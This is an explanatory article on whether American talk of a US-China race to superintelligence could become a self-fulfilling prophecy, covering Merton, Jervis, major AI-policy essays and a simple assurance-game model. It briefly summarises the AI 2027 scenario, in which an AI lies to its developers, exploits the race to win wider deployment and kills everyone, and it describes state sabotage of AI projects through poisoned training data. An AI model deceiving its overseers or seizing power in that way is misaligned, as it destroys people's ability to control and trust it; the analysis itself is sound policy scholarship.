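# Self-fulfilling race narratives in arguments about AI and autocracy

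## What it means for a claim about a race to be self-fulfilling

The race narrative is the public claim that the United States and China are competing to build superhuman artificial intelligence first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. American executives, officials and essayists have made versions of it since about 2017. Critics reply that the claim was false, or at least unproven, when people began to repeat it, and that repeating it may cause the race it describes. Sociologists call such a claim a self-fulfilling prophecy.

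Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry has overstated the race, and that the idea of a race to decisive dominance could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article opens with a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang took out in *The Washington Post* in January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company with contracts from the US Department of Defense. The advertisement was headlined "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code linking to a letter about China's growing capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning.

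Wang and his critics disagree both about what China is doing and about what happens when prominent Americans say that China is racing. These are separate questions, since someone could think that China isn't racing and that the talk is harmless, or that China was always going to race and that the talk still made matters worse.

### What the winner would win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between superintelligence and people could be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

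The race narrative also depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever holds it can overpower all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. Advocates of racing rarely use the term, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority" instead.

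*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lays out the reasoning that connects a technical lead to dominance. At some point AI systems can do most AI research. From then on, the country with the better systems improves them faster, so even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. That country then uses its systems for weapons research and finds ways to disable a rival's forces, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent. It can now disarm the rival, or threaten to, with little loss to itself. All of this assumes that the leader keeps control of its own superintelligence. If any step fails, a lead in AI is like a lead in aircraft or chips, which is valuable but which rivals can overcome.

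### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, set his main example in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings. The queue persuades other depositors that the rumour is true, so they join it, and within days the bank has failed. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals are enough to ruin even a sound bank. A prediction about Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit.

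Merton, an American sociologist, defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his example of international conflict, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps produce it.

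From this definition follow three things that a critic of the race narrative has to show:

1. When people began to make the claim, the race did not exist, or was weaker than they said.
2. The claim changed what somebody did.
3. Without the claim, the race would not have come anyway.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) gives a more exact definition. An actor X believes that Y has some property, acts on the belief, and thereby causes Y to acquire the property. Had X believed something else, X would have acted differently and Y would have turned out differently. Here X is Washington and Y is Beijing. The critic claims that Washington believed Beijing was racing for superintelligence and acted on that belief, and that Beijing began to race as a result. The critic must also believe that Beijing would have been less inclined to race if Washington had been less alarmed about it.

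Merton requires the initial belief to be false. Biggs loosens this to "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no settled fact that would make the belief true or false. In his example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand; what matters is that it would have dispersed if the police had held off. A government that has not yet decided how much it wants superintelligence is like that crowd, so the first condition can hold even if nobody can say for certain that China was not racing in 2024.

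Biggs also adds a requirement that Merton left implicit: at least some of the people involved must mistake what caused what. Depositors who ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money, for example, believe it was already failing. Merton called this a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the outcome as proof of having been right. If the Chinese government announced a crash programme for superintelligence tomorrow, Wang could say it proved him right, and his critics could say it was the damage they had warned of. Evidence about timing and motives might settle the disagreement, but the announcement alone would not.

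Merton's own example shows why the third condition is easy to neglect. Biggs reviews the statistical work on American bank failures and finds that runs did hit sound banks. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that escaped trouble. But in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 where Merton set his example, the banks that failed outright already differed from those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, and most of the banks that failed were probably in trouble already.

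### What else could explain the same facts

A merely accurate forecast can look the same as a self-fulfilling one, because in both cases somebody says that a race is coming and then it comes. Biggs's test is whether changing the belief would change the outcome. If China's leaders would have pursued superintelligence as soon as it looked feasible, whatever Americans wrote, then the essayists predicted the race without causing it.

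A common cause is harder to rule out. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave American writers a reason to predict a race and gave any government a reason to enter one. Talk of a race and the race itself could then both have grown without either causing the other. The fact that the talk came first is weak evidence that it caused the race, since an essay takes weeks to write and a data centre takes years to build.

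Some exaggerations change nothing. The New Yorker reported, and Transformer recounts, that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. If nobody acted on the warning, it fails the second condition, however misleading it was. An insincere claim can still be self-fulfilling. Biggs allows for a politician who knowingly provokes another state, provided the public mistakes the resulting conflict for unprovoked aggression.

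A false claim can also have large effects without becoming true. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". If the warning helped to defeat the bill, that would be a real consequence of the race narrative, and on some views a bad one. But the narrative would be self-fulfilling only if it helped bring about a Chinese project to build superintelligence.

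### Three contests under one name

People use "race" to mean commercial competition, rivalry between states, or an effort to reach superintelligence first in order to gain dominance. Much of the disagreement arises because people treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

Companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, and some are trying to build AGI. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

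The rivalry between the United States and China is about growth, chips, technical standards and weapons. It would continue even if every official in Washington and Beijing thought superintelligence was a fantasy. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Since October 2022, the United States has imposed broad export controls on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not deny any of this, and they call competition and rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now.

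Rivalry becomes a race to superintelligence for dominance only if at least one government believes something like the reasoning that Amadori and colleagues describe, and organises its effort around getting there first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, plainly meant this kind of race when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is less clear. It begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", then explains that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan uses the language of a race for dominance, but mostly describes rivalry between states.

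DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is an example of evidence that can be applied to the wrong claim. R1 was a strong reasoning model from a Chinese company, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it showed that "the race was very competitive". That was correct about companies, but the release was not evidence of whether the Chinese government wanted superintelligence. Official statements can be misread too, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who promises to develop it may mean factory software.

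Critics also switch between senses of "race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes a real, ongoing military and economic competition but denies that it has a finish line. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that if knowledge leaks at that rate, a lead is temporary, and the only lasting way to win would be to disable the other side by force. This argument challenges the idea that there is a prize to win, but governments might still compete for one they wrongly believe exists. Likewise, the absence of AGI from the Chinese government's plans for spreading AI applications through the economy is evidence about a race to superintelligence, but it has little bearing on rivalry in chips or weapons.

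### How the charge developed

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, such as neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adopted this distinction but added that in practice a race had "long since established itself", so the early version of the argument depended little on there being no race.

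The sharper accusation came in 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" and the congressional commission made its recommendation. Rendall and colleagues cite critics from that year including Grace Werner, who argued in the magazine Palladium that an AI arms race was not inevitable, and the journalist Garrison Lovely, who accused China hawks of manufacturing one. Lovely has since put more emphasis on business interests. In a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published in October 2026, he argues that stopping the AGI race is possible and that these interests stand in the way.

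Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the charge most fully in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which concludes that the story of a China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he still grants that a leading country might at some point be able to hold its advantage indefinitely. He also expects officials who find superintelligence fanciful to support some of the same measures as those who believe in it, because staying ahead in an important technology seems prudent. This makes his own charge harder to prove, since governments would have a reason to behave as if they were racing even if nobody had persuaded them of the race narrative.

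The argument spread in 2026. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, wrote that policymakers who treat AI as a race might create the threat they mean to counter. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collected essays on the same theme by diplomats, scholars and politicians. One contributor, Verity Harding, however, considered competition over AI inevitable and objected mainly to calling it an arms race.

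Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published their version in October 2026. Two of them had already argued, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that rhetoric had shifted towards a race but no race had begun. The newer paper argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. A race would carry three dangers: the United States might lose, the contest might lead to war, or humans might lose control of the systems they were building. As evidence that the race has not started, the paper notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. Its authors can judge China only by what it says and does in public, because a secret programme would leave much the same public record.

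These works are not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and the article in The Wire China, Transformer's article draws on research that its writer did with him, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion to support their own.

Most of the critics also predict that the claim will fulfil itself, which creates a difficulty for them. By October 2026 Americans had been making the claim loudly for more than two years. If China is still not racing, the claim was false when they made it and has not yet come true. If China has started, the critics have an outcome to explain but lose their simplest evidence that the claim was false. Their warning could also become a "suicidal prophecy", a term Merton mentioned in a footnote for a prediction that changes behaviour so that the predicted event never happens. If Washington heeded the critics and no race followed,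 it would be hard to prove that they had been right.

### From an essay to a Chinese programme

For the race narrative to fulfil itself, something written or said in the United States has to end in a change in what China does. The links are these:

1. American authors claim in public that the two countries are racing for superintelligence and dominance.
2. American officials adopt the claim and change policy because of it.
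3. People in China who follow AI read the essays, or reports of them and of the policy.
4. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage.
5. The Chinese government changes its conduct because of that conclusion.

The chain does not always need every link. Biggs distinguishes cases where Y comes to share X's belief from cases where X's actions change Y's incentives, even if Y rejects the belief or has never heard of it. Export controls can work in the second way, because they give a Chinese official a reason to pay for domestic chips whether or not that official has read Aschenbrenner. A security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, works this way. An essay could also alarm readers in Beijing directly, even if Washington did nothing. So if the second link broke, the essay could no longer influence China through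 American policy, but it could still do so through its Chinese readers.

Both routes end at the fifth link, where it again matters which of the three senses of "race" is meant. More Chinese money for chip factories would fit ordinary rivalry between states. A concerted government effort to centralise computing power would be closer to what the race narrative describes, but Transformer's writer found no sign of one in 2026.

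## What the essays of 2024 to 2026 say about China

Six texts published between June 2024 and May 2026 set out most of the argument. They contain descriptions of what China is doing, forecasts of what it will do, and calls for Washington to act. Whether the race narrative was false when Americans began to repeat it depends on which of these they wrote, because a description can be wrong when it is published, but a forecast about a government that hasn't made up its mind may not yet be true or false.

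### Aschenbrenner's sleeping rival

In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue for an American lead. In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground combat. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expects a billion automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead was in Iraq. He thinks it would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable the launchers, and missile defences would stop any missiles still launched.

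Aschenbrenner acknowledged that China was behind in 2024. He rated its models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs, and noted that American companies had invested far more in AI than Chinese ones had. But he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. Huawei's AI chips gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, but China could afford the extra expense. Electricity would be the harder problem for the largest data centres, but China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He considered security at American labs so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal their algorithms. If they stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, China would not need to train its own.

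Aschenbrenner also argues that a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends and that it might behave responsibly, but he argues that nobody should count on it, given its record, including the detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

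He also thinks a close race would be dangerous whoever won. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months of safety research at the most hazardous point, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. If its lead were only two months, such a pause would risk letting a rival overtake it. He calls the idea of solving this with a treaty "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. But if a few months' head start in superintelligence could decide everything, either side could gain a huge edge by starting a secret crash programme.

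Aschenbrenner wants a "healthy lead" for an American-led alliance. He asks Washington to secure the labs, build the largest data centres at home and bring the AI companies together with the military and intelligence services. In a chapter called "The Project", he extends this to a government effort to build superintelligence. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

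All of this is about a China that has not yet started its push for AGI. Aschenbrenner writes of what will follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expects that to happen as AI capabilities leap each year, software engineering begins to be automated, revenues grow rapidly, and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. He expects the same events to wake Washington. If he is right, progress in AI drives both countries' efforts, and essays like his make little difference.

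His list, though, includes a growing consensus that AGI is near, which widely read essays help to form. It also leaves out American policy. If the US government put its army and intelligence agencies behind a superintelligence project, Beijing would have a reason to respond even if AI revenue stayed flat. Aschenbrenner does foresee one reaction, a desperate attempt to sabotage the leader, which he hopes a timely deal would prevent. But he also advises Americans to assume that they will face a full-scale Chinese effort. Officials who take that advice will prepare for a race before there is one, whether or not his forecast was sound.

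### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published four months later in October 2024, reached a similar policy with a shorter argument. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health, poverty and the economy. Amodei sees no comparable reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it also makes surveillance and propaganda more effective. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He uses that term for systems that outperform Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can work alone for weeks.

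His "current guess" at how to get it is the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the AI to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and outmatched, and eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing with democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark observed that the strategy was gaining ground in American and allied security circles.

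In his pages on the strategy, Amodei says almost nothing about what China is doing. He mentions the country once, to say that American policymakers were wrong to expect trade to liberalise it. Otherwise, he proposes the strategy and predicts that isolated adversaries will come to terms. He does not discuss there the possibility that they might speed up their own programmes instead. He does say that the strategy would require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance threats and rewards.

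### Two texts of 2025 that warn against racing

Two months after his newspaper advertisement, Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argue that an outright bid to win the AI race would be a disaster. They accept much of Aschenbrenner's first premise, writing that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". But they conclude from this that no great power will let another gain sole possession.

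"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff between states that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, attack the data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Defence is hard because burying a large data centre makes construction take three to five times as long and does not stop hackers or disloyal staff. The paper therefore argues that this form of deterrence already exists, provided that governments understand their position.

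Hendrycks and colleagues object to the congressional commission's proposed Manhattan Project for reasons close to those of the race narrative's critics. They argue that satellites would spot the compound and that China "would not sit idle" while the United States sought power over it. The critics mostly fear that an alarmed China would build faster, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage. They also think that states compete because no authority stands above them and each must look after its own security. They say that governments in general already see AI as a route to military dominance.

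This kind of deterrence depends on Chinese leaders believing that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive, since they will not threaten an American project otherwise. To make the standoff stable, Washington would want Beijing to understand that argument, which critics of the race narrative would rather Beijing did not adopt. But if Beijing accepted the argument and doubted that it could sabotage an American project, it would have a motive to race.

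In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a dated story. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander, by the team's account, rewrote its material in a livelier style. In the story, China realises in 2026 that it is falling behind because it lacks computing power. It sends all its new AI chips to one site, which comes to hold a tenth of the world's computing power for AI. In 2027 it steals the weights of the best American model. The theft leads the American government to involve itself more in OpenBrain, the fictional leading company.

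Then OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them. China is only months behind, and the people in charge must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they press on. The AI cites the race to persuade people to deploy it ever more widely, and it kills everyone once it has enough robots. In the other ending they slow down and regain control, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up with power over humanity's future. So the danger that one group will seize permanent power comes from Americans as much as from the CCP.

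The story's account of China is a forecast. The easiest part to check is the single enormous computing site, which was due in 2026, and Transformer's writer saw no sign of it. The story contains no policy programme for Washington, and nobody could read the first ending as advice to race. A reader could still come away believing that China will centralise its chips and steal American models, because that is a premise of both endings.

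### The CCP by name

Amodei wrote mostly of autocracies in his 2024 essay, but in its sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of the CCP. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the 38-page sequel as it appeared on 26 January 2026. Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, ahead of democratic governments, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. His reasons are mostly descriptive: China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that he means no hostility towards the Chinese people, who would be the most likely victims.

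Amodei's essay gives autocracy a larger part in the argument than Aschenbrenner did. Amodei shares the fear that a leader in AI could pull away from everyone else, but he thinks a balance of power would be dangerous too. Even if several powers had strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. Arbel and Tokson's objection that no lead lasts long enough to win anything doesn't address this worry, because an autocracy would not need to be ahead of anyone to use AI against its own citizens.

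Amodei wants Washington to block sales of chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the CCP. Democracies would gain a few years and could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He does not think the delay could last longer, because China is determined to make its own chips. A temporary lead alone would therefore only postpone the repression he fears inside China. To prevent it, democracies would have to use their advantage while they had it, and he writes of containing autocracies and limiting their abuses. He even raises the idea that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists, which would put the CCP's survival at stake.

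Amodei rejects halting AI development because he thinks that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", since the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He supports this forecast with general incentives but gives no evidence of what Chinese leaders have said or planned. Elsewhere in the essay he calls the belief that AI must end in doom both false and self-fulfilling. He does not ask whether the belief that rivals will never stop could also be self-fulfilling, although two governments that each held it would have no reason to test it.

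### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, says the most about what China is doing now. It puts American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chinese labs have excellent researchers, but export controls leave them short of computing power. According to Anthropic, they keep up by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and carrying out "distillation attacks", in which they train their own models on answers collected from American models through fake accounts. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, its armed forces are buying commercial AI, and its police have used facial recognition in Xinjiang.

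These are mostly claims about commercial competition, state rivalry and repression. They could all be true of a government that had never considered superintelligence. Anthropic says that the CCP is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, but the CCP could want that for better factories and weapons. Anthropic cites the AI+ Initiative, the government's August 2025 programme for spreading AI applications through the economy, as evidence of how much Beijing values adoption.

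The paper then describes two futures. In the first, Washington tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese government puts them to use faster than Americans do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic asks policymakers to bring about the first future by closing the gaps in chip controls, punishing distillation and promoting exports of American AI.

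Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line after which one side has won. It prefers to describe a continuing contest over the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and each country's political stability. Yet it also calls the contest for leadership largely "a race for compute", and it expects advantages to build on themselves. A lead that kept growing this way would have much the same effect as a finish line. Anthropic argues that more computing power yields better algorithms, better models help design their successors, and a clear lead attracts allies who strengthen it.

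Some authors stand to gain from the policies they recommend. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic, which sells AI models, of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Wang's Scale AI also had defence contracts.

### The six texts compared

The second column of the table gives descriptions, the third forecasts and the last recommendations. The fourth, on autocracy, is mostly forecast too.

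| Text | China's present effort | What happens next | What autocracy adds to the stakes | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Behind; American companies have bet far more | The CCP wakes up, outbuilds America and steals its models | A dictator could lock in his rule | Secure the labs, keep a healthy lead, start a government project |
| Amodei, October 2024 | No account of Chinese AI | Isolated adversaries eventually accept terms | Stronger surveillance and propaganda | Lead an entente and block adversaries' access to chips |
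| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Governments in general seek dominance through AI | Rivals sabotage any bid for a monopoly | Surveillance could make a regime unshakable | Deter rivals, track chips, make chips at home, avoid a Manhattan Project |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Short of computing power as the story opens | China centralises its chips, then steals a model | Little; any group in control of superintelligence could seize power | No policy programme |
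| Amodei, January 2026 | Second to America; already uses AI for repression | China would keep going if democracies stopped | Permanent repression in China, perhaps worldwide | Sell no chips or chipmaking tools; use the time gained for safety |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Labs months behind, with help from smuggling and distillation | Near parity by 2028 unless Washington acts | Automated repression at home and abroad | Close chip loopholes, stop distillation, export American AI |

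The essays' descriptions of China grew more detailed over these two years, but the argument for urgency still rests mainly on forecasts, so it is hard to dismiss the essays as false reports. Aschenbrenner in particular agreed with his later critics that the CCP had not begun to race in 2024, but they disagree about what would make it start.

### Are there only two futures?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. The fourth is that the only two scenarios are American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI.

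Ding takes AI surveillance seriously and has written about it for years. But he thinks much more would have to happen before China's keeping pace in AI led to repression in other countries. He compares this fear to Americans' earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy, and thinks both wrongly assume that a technology spreads its maker's politics. He also doubts that countries will choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese system. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI.

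Anthropic calls the scenarios hypothetical and says that they illustrate how today's policies could shape 2028. That partly answers the charge, since two illustrations need not cover every possibility. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it expects them to go best when America is well ahead. But the paper's recommendations aim for the first scenario, and it considers no third. Its introduction also makes the second scenario sound worse than the full version does. The introduction says that China might overtake America and refers to an "authoritarian triumph", while in the full version Chinese models are still a few months behind. The paper leaves only two futures to choose from because it treats near parity as defeat.

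Ding's other main objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform militaries. He adds that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, which makes it less likely that China would win on adoption if the two countries' models were equally good. If he is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 would matter much less than Anthropic thinks.

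However, past technologies may be a poor guide to AI, because AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding grants that self-improving AI could spread faster than electricity did, but he expects organisations to adapt slowly. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after the AI. Ding's evidence is stronger for armies and whole economies than for software, where some of the military effects that worry Anthropic would come first.

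In ChinAI, Ding says that with unlimited time he would sketch several futures likelier than Anthropic's two, but he does not describe them. The self-fulfilling race that other critics describe would be a third future. Anthropic considers only a narrower version of it, in which the controls speed up China's chip industry, and replies that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls did.

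## How a public claim can set off a race

If the critics are right, talk can push two governments into a race that neither wants. Political scientists were studying how fear produces arms races long before AI became a common worry, and economists have worked out when public statements can make that fear worse. Their models can't establish whether this has happened between the United States and China, but they do show what each government would have to believe for it to happen.

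### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis starts with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. All of them would rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself. Jervis adds that voicing this suspicion makes the others fear that the speaker is about to leave. They become more likely to leave too, which gives him more reason to go. Critics accuse American essayists of setting off an AI race in much the same way.

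States also face the security dilemma, since what protects one can threaten another. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies. A data centre can create the same problem. American officials might want one to find weaknesses in their own networks before Chinese hackers do, but Chinese officials would know that it could also find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

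The dilemma is worst when a state that holds back would suffer badly if its rival didn't hold back too. A starving hunter can't risk waiting to see what the others do, as a well-fed one can. Jervis recalls the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The worst outcome is loss of sovereignty, which people fear more when the rival's ideology is very different from their own. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, whether or not the facts justify it.

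Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Even missiles were hard to count in the late 1950s, when Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. If Chinese officials can't measure an American lead in AI, they may rely more on what Americans say about it.

### Would tough talk provoke or deter?

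In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) contrasts two ways states misjudge each other. In the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, two states could settle their differences, but each wrongly sees the other as a menace. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how hard its rivals will fight, perhaps because it sees their offers of compromise as weakness.

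These models lead to opposite conclusions about an essay arguing that America must beat China to superintelligence. If the two countries are in a spiral, the essay frightens a Chinese government that might have held back, and Americans would do better to offer reassurance. If China's leaders are determined to dominate, the essay warns them that Americans will resist, while a softer tone might tempt them to try.

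Jervis argues that disputes over the two models are mostly about what the other state wants, which no general theory can settle. He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume that their own good intentions are obvious to everyone. His 1978 article quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty, and cited the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. An official who reasons this way will take any Chinese response to American policy as proof that China was racing all along.

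People who know about spirals can make the opposite mistake and underestimate a real threat. Many British leaders of the 1930s blamed the First World War on needless mutual fear, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure.

Two states can also escalate step by step without the misperception that the spiral model blames. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew this way through the 1930s until the attack on Pearl Harbor, but in Jervis's view the steps mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up trying to dominate China, and the United States would rather fight than let it succeed. Washington and Beijing could likewise speed up their AI programmes in response to each other without either having misread anything. Critics who blame the race narrative therefore need evidence that the two governments'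 aims were compatible to begin with.

Because the other side's intentions are hard to know, Jervis advises governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong. He recommends combining firmness with promises and a believable willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admits that this is difficult and that neither officials nor academics have fully worked out how to do it.

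### A worked example

Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A government that races alone gets 3, and one that restrains alone gets 0. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it doubts that the other will show restraint. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

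If a government believes its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, its expected payoff from restraint is 4*p*, because restraint brings 4 if the rival also shows restraint and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff from racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more.

Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 0.8. Its expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Then a run of American essays and speeches lowers its estimate to 0.6. The expected payoff is now 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so Beijing races, even though it would still prefer that neither side race.

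The same drop in trust elsewhere on the scale would not change what a government does. A government that goes from 0.95 to 0.75 still restrains itself, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.4 was already racing. So the critics' argument works best if Beijing was fairly trusting before the essays appeared, but not so trusting that it would have kept restraining itself afterward.

Talk can also change what a government thinks it would lose by falling behind. Suppose Beijing comes to believe that the Communist Party would lose power if China fell behind. The payoff from restraining alone is now −4. The average payoff from restraint falls to 8*p* − 4, and the threshold rises from 2/3 to 6/7, or about 0.86. A government that still puts the chance of American restraint at 0.8 now expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it races even though it has learned nothing new about American plans.

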